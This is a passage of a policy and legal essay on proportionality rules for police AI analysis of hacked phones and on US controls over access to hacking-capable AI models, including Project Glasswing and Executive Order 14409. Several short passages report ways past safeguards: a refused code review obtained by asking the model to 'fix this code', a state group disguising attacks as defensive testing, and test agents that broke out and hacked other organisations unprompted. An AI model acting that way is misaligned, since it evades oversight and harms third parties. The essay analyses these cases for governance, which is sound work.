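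In April 2026 the High Court ruled on police facial recognition again, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The claimants did not argue proportionality, so the court considered only whether the London force's policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and found for the police. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the court therefore did not examine whether the technology is necessary. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, intends to appeal.

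Thompson's experience shows how quickly a negligible intrusion can become a serious one. In February 2024, the software matched Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still detained Thompson, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. A person had checked the machine's result, as the safeguards require, but the mistake still affected him.

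### Three hard cases

Suppose a model reads all 40,000 messages on the suspected dealer's phone and flags nothing. If police then delete the copy, nobody has learned anything about the sister, and the comparison with Bridges is fairly close. The German Federal Constitutional Court took a stricter view of a similar case in 2018, holding that scanning a car's number plate interferes with the driver's rights even if there is no match and the system deletes the record immediately. The interference is small, but it should count when police do the same thing to millions of people.

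The answer changes if police keep the copy. They could run a better model on it next year, or ask about tax evasion instead of cocaine. A "nothing found" result would then give the sister little protection, because it applies only to the question police asked that day.

In a second case, the model infers an illness that nobody wrote down. The man's messages mention a pharmacy, a cancelled football match, and not being allowed to eat before an appointment on Tuesday. No single message is medical, but the model combines them and reports that he probably has cancer. A judge who asked only what was stored on the phone would have missed this, because the conclusion did not exist until the model produced it. A detective could have made the same guess, but only after noticing a few remarks among thousands.

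This is strong evidence that some of the intrusion occurs after collection, and it shows why the purpose of a search matters. The man's health is irrelevant to whether he sells cocaine, so a tool that cannot report on health would be a less intrusive way to investigate him. If police were looking for a missing person who needed urgent treatment, the same inference might be the most useful result. A wrong inference is also harmful, because an officer may treat the man as ill when he isn't.

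Finally, suppose the model identifies three of the man's 300 contacts as probable accomplices, and police hack their phones as well. If all three are innocent, the model's false-alarm rate is 1%. If each newly hacked phone also has 300 contacts and the false-alarm rate stays the same, police will wrongly hack 3 phones in the first round, 9 in the second and 27 in the third, or 39 in total, assuming no contacts overlap.

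In Britain, police would normally need a new warrant for each of these people, which gives a commissioner a chance to stop the chain. That protection is weaker where one warrant covers a group, or under the Dutch rules that let intelligence services add some devices without waiting for new approval. The commissioner also needs to know how often the model is wrong, because a statement like "The software rated him 93% likely to be involved" may sound persuasive even if nobody has tested the score on people like him.

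### British guidance

Janjeva and colleagues' framework, published through the Alan Turing Institute, would help an official notice most of these problems. It groups its questions under six factors, and the table gives one question for each, adapted to the suspected dealer's phone.

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Could police analyse three months of messages instead of five years? |
| Results | Could a flag lead to more data collection? |
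| Human inspection | Does an officer check a result before another system uses it? |
| Tool design | Can the user change the score at which the model flags a message? |
| Data management | Who can open the copy, and when must police delete it? |
| Timelines and resources | Is anybody in immediate danger, or is there time for a slower, more accurate method? |

The framework covers a model's training and testing as well as its use. Police might want to keep the dealer's messages to train a better model, which could reduce intrusion in later cases by flagging fewer innocent people. But the sister's messages might then stay in a police system long after the case ended. One question in the framework is therefore whether artificial or anonymised data would do instead. The framework also recommends measuring whether the promised reduction in intrusion happens.

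They also recommend monitoring what happens over time when several systems use one another's results. A judge who approves each system separately may never see their combined effect. A force could start by counting its automated systems and mapping which ones use the results of others.

The framework rests on interviews and focus groups with only 14 participants, drawn from government agencies, law enforcement and lawyers outside government. Academics and people without operational experience played a smaller part. The participants rarely or never mentioned how intrusion scales from one person to many, which is the issue Keenan raised. The framework still includes a question about this, but no guidance on how much weight an official should give the answer.

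The questions were deliberately designed not to produce a score that declares a hack proportionate. Several people interviewed for the paper feared that numbers would give false confidence. A system that rated one hack as a 30% intrusion and another as 31% would look precise without being so. The drawback is that two officials could give the same answer to every question and still reach opposite conclusions.

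The Technology Advisory Panel built on this work in its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), which groups the questions by four stages in a model's life. At the concept stage, developers should explain why the task needs AI rather than a simpler system with fixed rules. During development, they should consider what sensitive facts the model could infer, which would include the illness that was never written down.

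During operation, users should check that the data resembles the data used to test the model, and that they can stop partway to avoid producing unnecessary results. A model tested on drug dealers' messages might perform badly on teenagers' messages. The last stage, which the panel calls exploitation, concerns what people and other systems do with the results. Here the panel asks, among other things, whether a result goes straight into another model without a person checking it. In its overall evaluation, the panel also asks whether human judgement is involved before the system triggers more data collection.

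None of this guidance is binding. The panel states that its aid is neither the legal test of proportionality nor the policy of the commissioner's office (IPCO). Leveson could probably make some of the panel's questions compulsory. He has already used a legal power to make agencies state the period covered by requests for stored data, and a similar rule could require agencies applying for hacking warrants to state what software will read the data and how often it makes mistakes.

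The Investigatory Powers Act imposes one continuing duty on agencies, which is to ensure that any selection of material from bulk interception for examination is necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances". Janjeva and colleagues take this to require a fresh assessment each time, whether a person or software examines the material. An agency might argue that a model that only sorts messages has not selected anything yet. Parliament could remove the doubt by stating that the duty covers automated analysis.

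### Binding rulings in Germany and the EU

German law has gone further. In February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to analyse data from different police databases together. Hesse was already doing this with a system from Palantir. The analysis used data the police had already obtained for other purposes and required no new collection.

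The court held that automated analysis interferes with privacy rights separately from the original collection, because it can produce new knowledge about people. The severity of the interference depends on the kind and amount of data and the methods the law allows. If a law permits very broad analysis, police may use it only to protect especially important interests, such as a person's life, from a sufficiently specific danger. A legislature that wants a lower threshold has to restrict the data or the methods.

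The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. In the meantime, Hesse's police could not include data from certain highly intrusive measures in the analysis. One of these was the remote search of computers, or government hacking.

Under this ruling, a machine's reading can be an intrusion, which is an unstated assumption of the scarce-attention argument. The ruling also deals well with the inferred illness, because a judge would have to consider what the analysis could reveal as well as what the police had stored. But it binds only German authorities, and it concerned searches across large police databases. It does not settle how much using AI adds to the intrusion when police have a warrant to read one suspect's phone.

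The EU's Court of Justice ruled on police access to a single phone in *Landeck* in October 2024. Austrian customs officers had found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel, and police seized the phone of the man it was addressed to. They tried to unlock it without telling him or getting permission from a court or prosecutor. He found out only when he challenged the seizure. The Court of Justice held that EU data protection rules for the police applied to the attempts even though they failed.

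The court allowed police access to phones in investigations of less serious crimes too, but required national law to specify the relevant offences or categories of offences, and the police to respect proportionality. Except in justified emergencies, a court or independent body must approve access beforehand. Police must also tell the person affected the grounds for access once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation. The judges thought access to a phone could be a very serious interference because its photographs, messages and browsing history may allow precise conclusions about someone's private life.

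*Landeck* binds EU member states but not Britain, which has left the EU. It concerned a phone that police already held, and it does not require separate approval for analysing the contents with AI. Its reasoning could still support such a requirement. If access is serious because of what police can conclude from the data, a tool that lets them conclude much more should make that access more serious.

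### Limits on later use

In *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (2015), Kerr proposes a different solution for the United States. He accepts that police often have to copy a whole computer because they cannot know in advance where the evidence is, but argues that they should be allowed to use only the data the warrant entitled them to look for. Under the usual "plain view" rule, by contrast, officers who come across evidence of another crime during a lawful search can often use it.

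If a model searching the suspected dealer's phone found signs that his sister had cheated on her taxes, Kerr's rule would prevent the police from using that evidence against her. The rule has an advantage over limiting the search itself, because the judge does not have to predict what the software will be able to do. It would also give police less reason to search the whole phone for unrelated crimes.

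In *State v. Mansor* (2018), Oregon's Supreme Court adopted a rule similar to Kerr's proposal. Police investigating an injury to a baby had grounds to search the father's computer for what he looked up shortly before he called for help, but they examined a much longer period of his internet history. The court held that the state could not use information that the warrant did not authorise police to search for, unless an exception to the warrant requirement applied. The ruling rests on Oregon's constitution, so it does not bind other states or the federal courts.

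The rule would be hardest to defend if the model found evidence of a murder. A legislature could make an exception for the most serious crimes and require a judge to approve each use, though too many exceptions would restore the incentive to search everything. Police might also use the forbidden information as a lead and then find other evidence for court. An inspector would need a record of what the model reported and who saw it to detect this.

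Use restrictions are also a weaker protection against intelligence services, which often act on information without taking anyone to court. A rule against using hacked data as evidence would constrain them less than a rule against putting it in an intelligence report, sharing it with an ally or using it to choose the next phone to hack.

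## Rules on access to AI models that can hack

A warrant limits one hack, or at most one operation, but an AI model that finds software flaws can enable thousands of hacks. Developers and governments have therefore begun to control who may use such models. In the United States, the developers and the White House make most of these decisions, largely without a statute governing how they do so.

### Why a model is harder to control than a flaw

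Fixing one flaw doesn't stop a model from finding others. Any control therefore has to limit access to the model, and that depends on who holds its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can serve the model over the internet, where it can check who its customers are, refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. It can also stop serving the model overnight or never release it. None of these controls work once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them and run the model privately, and the developer cannot recall them. Someone who stole the weights could also run the model without these controls.

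A developer that wants to publish its weights can try leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This limit applies to every copy of the model, but Tech Policy Press points out that cheap further training, such as fine-tuning, can change what a model can do. Someone with the weights could therefore teach it some of what the developer left out. The omission also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks in order to repair software.

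A developer that hosts its own model still has to tell defenders from attackers, whose requests often look alike. Some developers have therefore started to vet customers as well as requests.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took this approach on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie published on Schneier on Security, reports that Mythos turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

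The restricted release, Project Glasswing, gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. In total, roughly 50 organisations had access.

Partners were to use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and another $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. *Project Glasswing*, a separate set of notes on the model's technical documentation, explains that automated classifiers monitor partners' activity but don't block it. This is sensible for people who need working exploits to test their own systems, but it also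 means that a dishonest employee of a partner could obtain an exploit before Anthropic noticed.

When Anthropic planned to admit about 70 more organisations that spring, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power for everyone. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company nevertheless invited about 150 more in June, for a total of around 200. Anthropic also offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help partners find flaws faster. By then it thought the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them.

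Anthropic has since moved from one closed model to two versions of the same model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5.1, the next public version, came out on 1 September. According to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable 5.1 declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to one of Anthropic's Opus models, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers.

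A programmer at a small hospital can now use most of the model's capabilities without Anthropic's approval, and needs vetting only for the riskiest work. But the public version still has the ability to hack, so the public's safety depends on how well Fable's safeguards detect dangerous requests.

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI similarly withheld its GPT-5.4-Cyber model from the general public because of the danger, as Schneier and Lie note.

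### What section 3 of the order provides

In June 2026 the government gave itself a role in these decisions through section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things with other parts of the government.

One is a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's assessment.

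The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the order, the government's 30 days of early access end when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Breaking Defense (2026) instead described the period as early access for both agencies and selected companies before publication. If a developer planned to give the model to banks and software makers on 1 May, the government could have it from 1 April, a month before most of the defenders.

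Breaking Defense also reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. The director can indeed designate a model without its developer's agreement, but section 3 does not require anyone to hand over an unreleased model. Its last paragraph states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. Hiding everything else is much harder to justify. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot learn the criteria, which companies are covered or who the trusted partners are. The government could publish the kinds of ability that count and a rough description of the threshold without revealing any questions.

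A single test can also go out of date, because a model that passes could later gain a skill it lacked when tested through fine-tuning. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger for review, including a classified one, needs checks for important changes after training, reports of incidents and a way to update the criteria.

### The NSA as judge and user

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the final decision belongs to the head of an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA is a natural choice because few other organisations know as much about what makes an exploit useful. But it has this expertise because it hacks foreign networks, and a model that finds flaws would help it do so.

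According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order has agencies coordinate on how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive operations. The order's text allows "use" requirements on the government's early access, so a developer could ask the NSA not to search for flaws to exploit during the 30 days. The order itself does not forbid such searches. Newly discovered flaws should then go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but the NSA itself would submit them.

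Section 3 does not require reports to Congress, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company that thought the NSA had classified its model wrongly, or had misused its access, would need to find another law to rely on.

Little is publicly known about whether government agencies already use such models to hack. Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and the government discussed work on Mythos with the company, but neither fact shows that an agency has used the model to break into anything. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has warned that governments may be using harmful capabilities that companies build or test.

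Government hacking with an AI model that runs on the developer's servers could in principle leave better evidence than hacking with spyware, because the developer may have a log of every request. This advantage disappears when an agency runs the model on its own classified systems, because an inspector would then have to get the logs from the agency.

### What has happened since June

The government's deadline for the framework was 1 August, and a White House official said it was complete by then (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, staff went over it with companies, and Forlini (2026) called it a "current draft" in Fortune, so it may not have been quite final.

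The White House has shown the framework only to participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

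Independent information about advanced models had already become scarcer. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that in June the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body that tests these models, to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI could keep testing, but only the government would see the results.

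Two releases that month show most clearly how the government uses its influence. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center called this a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the controls forced the models out of public access altogether. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality.

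The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory is a poor fit for a model that users access remotely, because a foreign user has at most potential access to dangerous outputs that do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count as release. A rule written under President Biden would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025.

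Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and says the government vetted these partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of any way to challenge the action in court. It argues that a president could use secret rules to give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

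These are only two cases, and OpenAI might have agreed to wait even if nothing had happened to Anthropic. But it is hard to call the request voluntary when a competitor had lost its public model two weeks earlier. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system unless an existing statute or a new act of Congress authorized it. An informal request avoids that problem because, if the company complies, a court has nothing to review.

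### The three bills

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give the government explicit powers over the release of frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who approves a release | Who inspects | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No licence, and no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government |
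| MONITOR Act | The government, before every release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | No licence, but models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce secretary |

The choice of inspector may matter as much as the power to block. An independent organisation can stay separate from the agencies that hack, but if developers choose and pay it, it has a reason to please them. A government evaluator does not depend on the developer for income. But an evaluator who watches a new model find flaws in common software learns things the NSA would like to know, so the law would need to limit what evaluators can pass on.

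Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before a company uses them internally, because a model can attack other systems before anyone outside the company has access to it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

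Each bill would give the main role to Commerce instead of the NSA, which would separate the decision from the agency with the strongest interest in hacking. This change would not remove political pressure, since the June export controls also came from Commerce.

### Defenders who have to wait

Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they objected to a private company deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. They called for internationally coordinated independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

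Their case for audits rests partly on what Anthropic left out. The company reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings 89% of the time, but that figure does not measure how often the model reports a flaw in sound code. Outsiders would need that false-alarm rate to judge how much skilled labour Mythos saves or how dangerous it is in unskilled hands. Results from Glasswing have since removed most of the doubt about whether the model finds serious flaws, but they do not replace a published false-alarm rate.

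Schneier and Lie also expected Mythos to work best on widely used software, because its training data contains so much of it. The launch partners make or protect much of that software. An attacker who understands medical devices or industrial control systems could use a similar model to find flaws that nobody at Anthropic would recognise, while the specialists who defend those systems wait for access.

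On the day of the announcement, the developer Simon Willison supported restricting access to the model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. Wider access would help more defenders, but each organisation added is another place from which an account or an exploit could leak.

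How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people install fixes. Healey reports an average of 243 days, at which pace an organisation that received a fix on 7 April 2026 would install it around 6 December. By May, Google believed that an attacker had developed a zero-day exploit with AI, and by June Fable 5 was public. Two months is plenty for a browser that updates itself within days, but far too short for a hospital scanner that needs a technician's visit. Most makers of such equipment were not in the first group of partners.

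The restriction may also have mattered less than it seemed to. According to Schneier and Lie, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If attackers could do the same, withholding Mythos protected people less than Anthropic hoped, though defenders without access also lost less. Aisle's work does not show that the public models were equally dangerous, because finding a flaw for the first time is harder than reproducing a published result.

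Schneier and Lie's request for audits has made some progress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the developers choose the auditors and keep the findings private, outside researchers will still be unable to check the false-alarm rate.

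## Whether the record on hacking carries over to AI

Anyone who has followed the disputes over spyware will recognise much of the dispute over Mythos and Fable. The criteria are secret, and the intelligence agency that judges the models has its own reasons to use them. It is tempting to conclude that controls on AI will go wrong in the same ways. In full, the argument runs:

1. Government hacking and dual-use AI share certain features: secrecy, a state that is both user and regulator, private suppliers, scarce expertise, and rules that the executive can revoke.
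2. These features caused the controls on hacking to fall short.
3. A feature that weakened controls in one field will weaken similar controls in another, unless something there offsets it.
4. So similar controls on AI will fall short in similar ways.

This is a reconstruction, because writers who compare AI with spyware usually rely on only part of it.

The claim about causes is the hardest to prove. No country has run the same controls on hacking with and without secrecy, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Secrecy clearly mattered when the Foreign Office withheld documents from IPCO for ten months, since hardly anyone outside government knew enough to complain. Revocable rules are a weaker explanation for what happened at ICE. It reactivated its contract with Paragon while the spyware order was apparently still in force, which suggests that an executive may not need to revoke a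 rule if it can decide how strictly to enforce it.

It is also uncertain whether causes carry over from one technology to another. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. Which one fits best depends partly on whether dangerous AI still needs hardware that governments can monitor in the future. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that an analogy can inform policy even when the technologies differ. A sensible way to use the hacking record is to check each of its features separately, since AI may share only some of them.

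### Testing the shared features

Secrecy is at least as strong where intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies as a step toward using AI on classified systems, including top-secret ones, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. The EU's AI Act exempts national security uses, and governments can apply that label too broadly. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes how Spain cited national security when it refused to release the source code of a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the release in 2025. The models themselves are much less secret. Anyone can pay to use Fable and test what it does, but an independent researcher could not do that with Pegasus.

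The government's conflict of interest carries over to AI too. Under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models need special treatment. Just Security cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. If these reports are right, the NSA is judging the same type of product that it uses for hacking. But governments want AI for much more than hacking, so more departments have a reason to object if the NSA dominates.

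Congress has not settled who should be in charge. One bill would let the homeland security secretary halt frontier models, and another would leave a "kill switch" in private hands. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) caution that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about such choices.

Private companies supply both spyware and frontier AI models, but fewer companies could replace a frontier developer than a spyware supplier. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, found that when a government sanctions one spyware supplier, others have enough financial motive to take its place. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. A control on one AI developer should therefore have more effect than a sanction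 on one spyware company, at least until somebody publishes a comparable model.

A shortage of experts will probably cause overseers more trouble with AI than it did with hacking. The shortage used to limit how many people could hack, but it also left inspectors with too few colleagues who understood the tools. AI is removing the limit on hackers. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that only a handful of companies had the talent to maintain zero-days for Apple's iOS, and that AI can now help at every stage of finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, Britain's Technology Advisory Panel still has about six part-time members. Inspectors can use AI too, but they need someone who can tell whether its answers are right.

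Executive power over the rules is also greater in AI. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the June export controls the "least answerable" instrument the administration had. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of receiving its letter. Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority was plausible but wants Congress to set standards and a process. A statute would make the rules harder to revoke, though Britain's experience shows that statutes can also have gaps.

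### How a model differs from an exploit

Unlike an exploit, which does one job, an AI model that finds software flaws may also write payroll software and translate letters. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) list the breadth of a system's abilities and how easily people can adapt it among the main influences on whether it does more harm or good. One system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. A control on the whole system therefore restricts many uses that nobody objects to.

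The dispute behind the June export controls shows how hard it is to separate these uses. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws.

Katie Moussouris read the research behind the dispute and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, so the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then turned the results into scripts that test the fixes, which took several manual steps. Defenders need such scripts to check a repair, but attackers might use much the same scripts to find machines that haven't been repaired.

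Most use of AI is also civilian and open, which affects how soon people notice a bad control. When Anthropic withdrew its models, businesses had to stop work mid-task, and Fable was back within three weeks. Someone whose phone an agency wrongly hacks may never find out. Excessive limits on public AI will probably meet quick resistance, while weak limits on the government's own use could go unnoticed for years.

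Private firms hold the strongest models, so even the NSA may need a developer's cooperation. But the developer's safeguards do not stop every misuse. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group disguised its requests to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group attacked about thirty organisations, and that the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

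Spyware customers depend on a supplier for new exploits, whereas anyone with a model's published weights no longer needs the developer. But published models have lagged behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap is smaller for an ordinary customer, and newer open models have probably narrowed it further.

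Another difference is that an AI agent can break into a system that no person chose to target. In 2026, AI agents in security tests broke into other organisations' systems without instructions to target them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its own agents did this. Woodward and Rogoyski reject calling such agents "rogue" and blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. This assigns responsibility fairly, but it does not solve the problem for warrants. If police have permission to hack one server and their agent moves on to another, no officer has considered whether the second intrusion is necessary.

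Rules about releasing models to the public would also miss accidents inside a company. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

### What each control would attach to

Each control on hacking applies to something specific, such as an intrusion or a flaw. The AI equivalents in this table are inferences from how the controls work.

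| Control | In hacking, attaches to | In AI, could attach to | What might escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | An intrusion | A use, such as searching hacked data with a named model | Civilian uses, because judges could not approve each one |
| Equities review | A flaw | A model, or each flaw it finds | Models with published weights |
| Procurement ban | A class of product | A purchase | Models that an agency already has or can download |
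| Oversight body | An agency | An institution, either the agency or the developer | Actions that neither of them records |

The equities review would change most. Telling a software maker about a flaw lets the maker fix it, but nobody can remove a model's ability to find flaws without making the model less useful for defence. A board reviewing a model would have to decide who gets it first and how long they have it before others do. It would be simpler to keep the existing review and apply it to every flaw that a government's models find.

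Rozenshtein distinguishes three kinds of control on a model, which could cover its weights, its dangerous outputs or any access to it. An export control on weights would not affect customers who use the model online, but it would affect the developer's foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to make the model safer.

A purchasing rule could depend on the buyer's purpose instead of the product. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a "catch-all" clause in the EU's export rules that can cover unlisted items if a member state or exporter believes they are intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A similar test for public bodies buying AI would not require a list of every dangerous model, but an agency should not be the only judge of its own intentions.

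Oversight carries over most easily, because an inspector's remit can follow the agency whatever tools it uses.

### One search of a million phones

Suppose police hack an encrypted phone network with a million users under a single warrant, like EncroChat on a larger scale. They want a frontier model to search every phone for signs of a planned killing. If each phone holds 40,000 messages, the model would have to read 40 billion. At 30 seconds per message, officers would need about 333 million hours to read them all, so the search would be impractical without AI.

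The judge would have to decide whether the hack was proportionate and served a single investigation. In the EncroChat case, it mattered that the NCA had judged nearly all use of the network to be criminal. If most of the million users are ordinary people, the judge should probably refuse. But a British warrant need not state how officers will search the data, so a judge might approve the hack without hearing about the model. A separate approval for the search would solve this if the application stated the question, the model version and its error rate. Even if the model wrongly flagged only one innocent user in a thousand, police would have about 1,000 innocent people to investigate.

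An equities review would consider the flaw that let the police in, but the board would have no say over the search. The case for disclosing the flaw is strong if it also affects phones outside the network or if a widely available AI model found it. However, a contractor might keep its method secret, and the board might then never learn of the flaw.

A procurement ban would probably not help. The US spyware order covers tools that get into a computer remotely, whereas this model only reads what police have already copied. The police may also already have the model, having bought it to summarise reports. The developer's contract could forbid mass surveillance, but people would not have that protection if the contract instead allowed "all lawful uses" or if the police ran an open-weight model.

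An oversight body could examine the search afterwards if the police had kept their instructions to the model, the exact model used and its results. The body should also check some phones that the model did not flag. Inspection would be harder if the model could also take actions, such as using a password found in one message to log in to an account that the warrant did not cover.

Just Security proposes safeguards for AI hacking by private contractors that would also be useful here. They include tamper-proof logs, a way for operators to shut the system down, and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. These would help people stop an unauthorised login or discover it quickly, but the login would still have happened without anyone's approval.

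Under British or American rules, every institution in this example could do its job, and the police could still decide on their own whether to run automated analysis on the contents of a million phones. This is an inference, and no court appears to have considered such a case. Germany would be better placed because its constitutional court treats automated analysis as a separate intrusion.

### Whether the controls on hacking failed

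People who study the spyware market judge the record most harshly. An article in Lawfare concludes that many efforts by governments and others have failed to address the problem effectively or comprehensively. FinFisher and Hacking Team went out of business, but other companies took their place. More than twenty countries have signed a code of practice under the Pall Mall Process, but a report from the Atlantic Council notes that the code is not binding.

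The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) applies this lesson to AI. Spyware companies set up foreign subsidiaries to avoid export controls, as Israel's QuaDream did to reach European customers. The article cites a report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely links to the Chinese military. The article recommends that governments find out who really owns the buyers and track key staff who move to new companies, but it does not recommend abandoning export controls.

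This is good evidence that controls on named companies and countries are easy to avoid, but much weaker evidence about warrants or inspections, because those were not designed to stop spyware from crossing borders.

Others think that controls have partly worked. When the sanctions over Predator were new, John Scott-Railton of The Citizen Lab told The Record that the effect of American action had so far been "remarkable". That now looks optimistic, since the Treasury has lifted some of those sanctions. The security consultant Ivezic (2026), in *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*, makes a similar case for cybersecurity institutions in general, including outside testing and laws that require companies to report breaches. Ivezic accepts that these often fail, but credits them with ending a period when only the software maker's judgement counted.

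The record offers some support for the inference that warrants and inspections made abuse by democratic governments visible, though neither author claims this. IPCO's inspectors, for example, found that police forces handled hacked data inconsistently. But the repeated irregularities in France show that discovering a problem does not guarantee that it will be corrected. The controls are also difficult to judge from known abuses alone, because the public rarely hears about a hack that an agency decided not to request.

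### Other precedents

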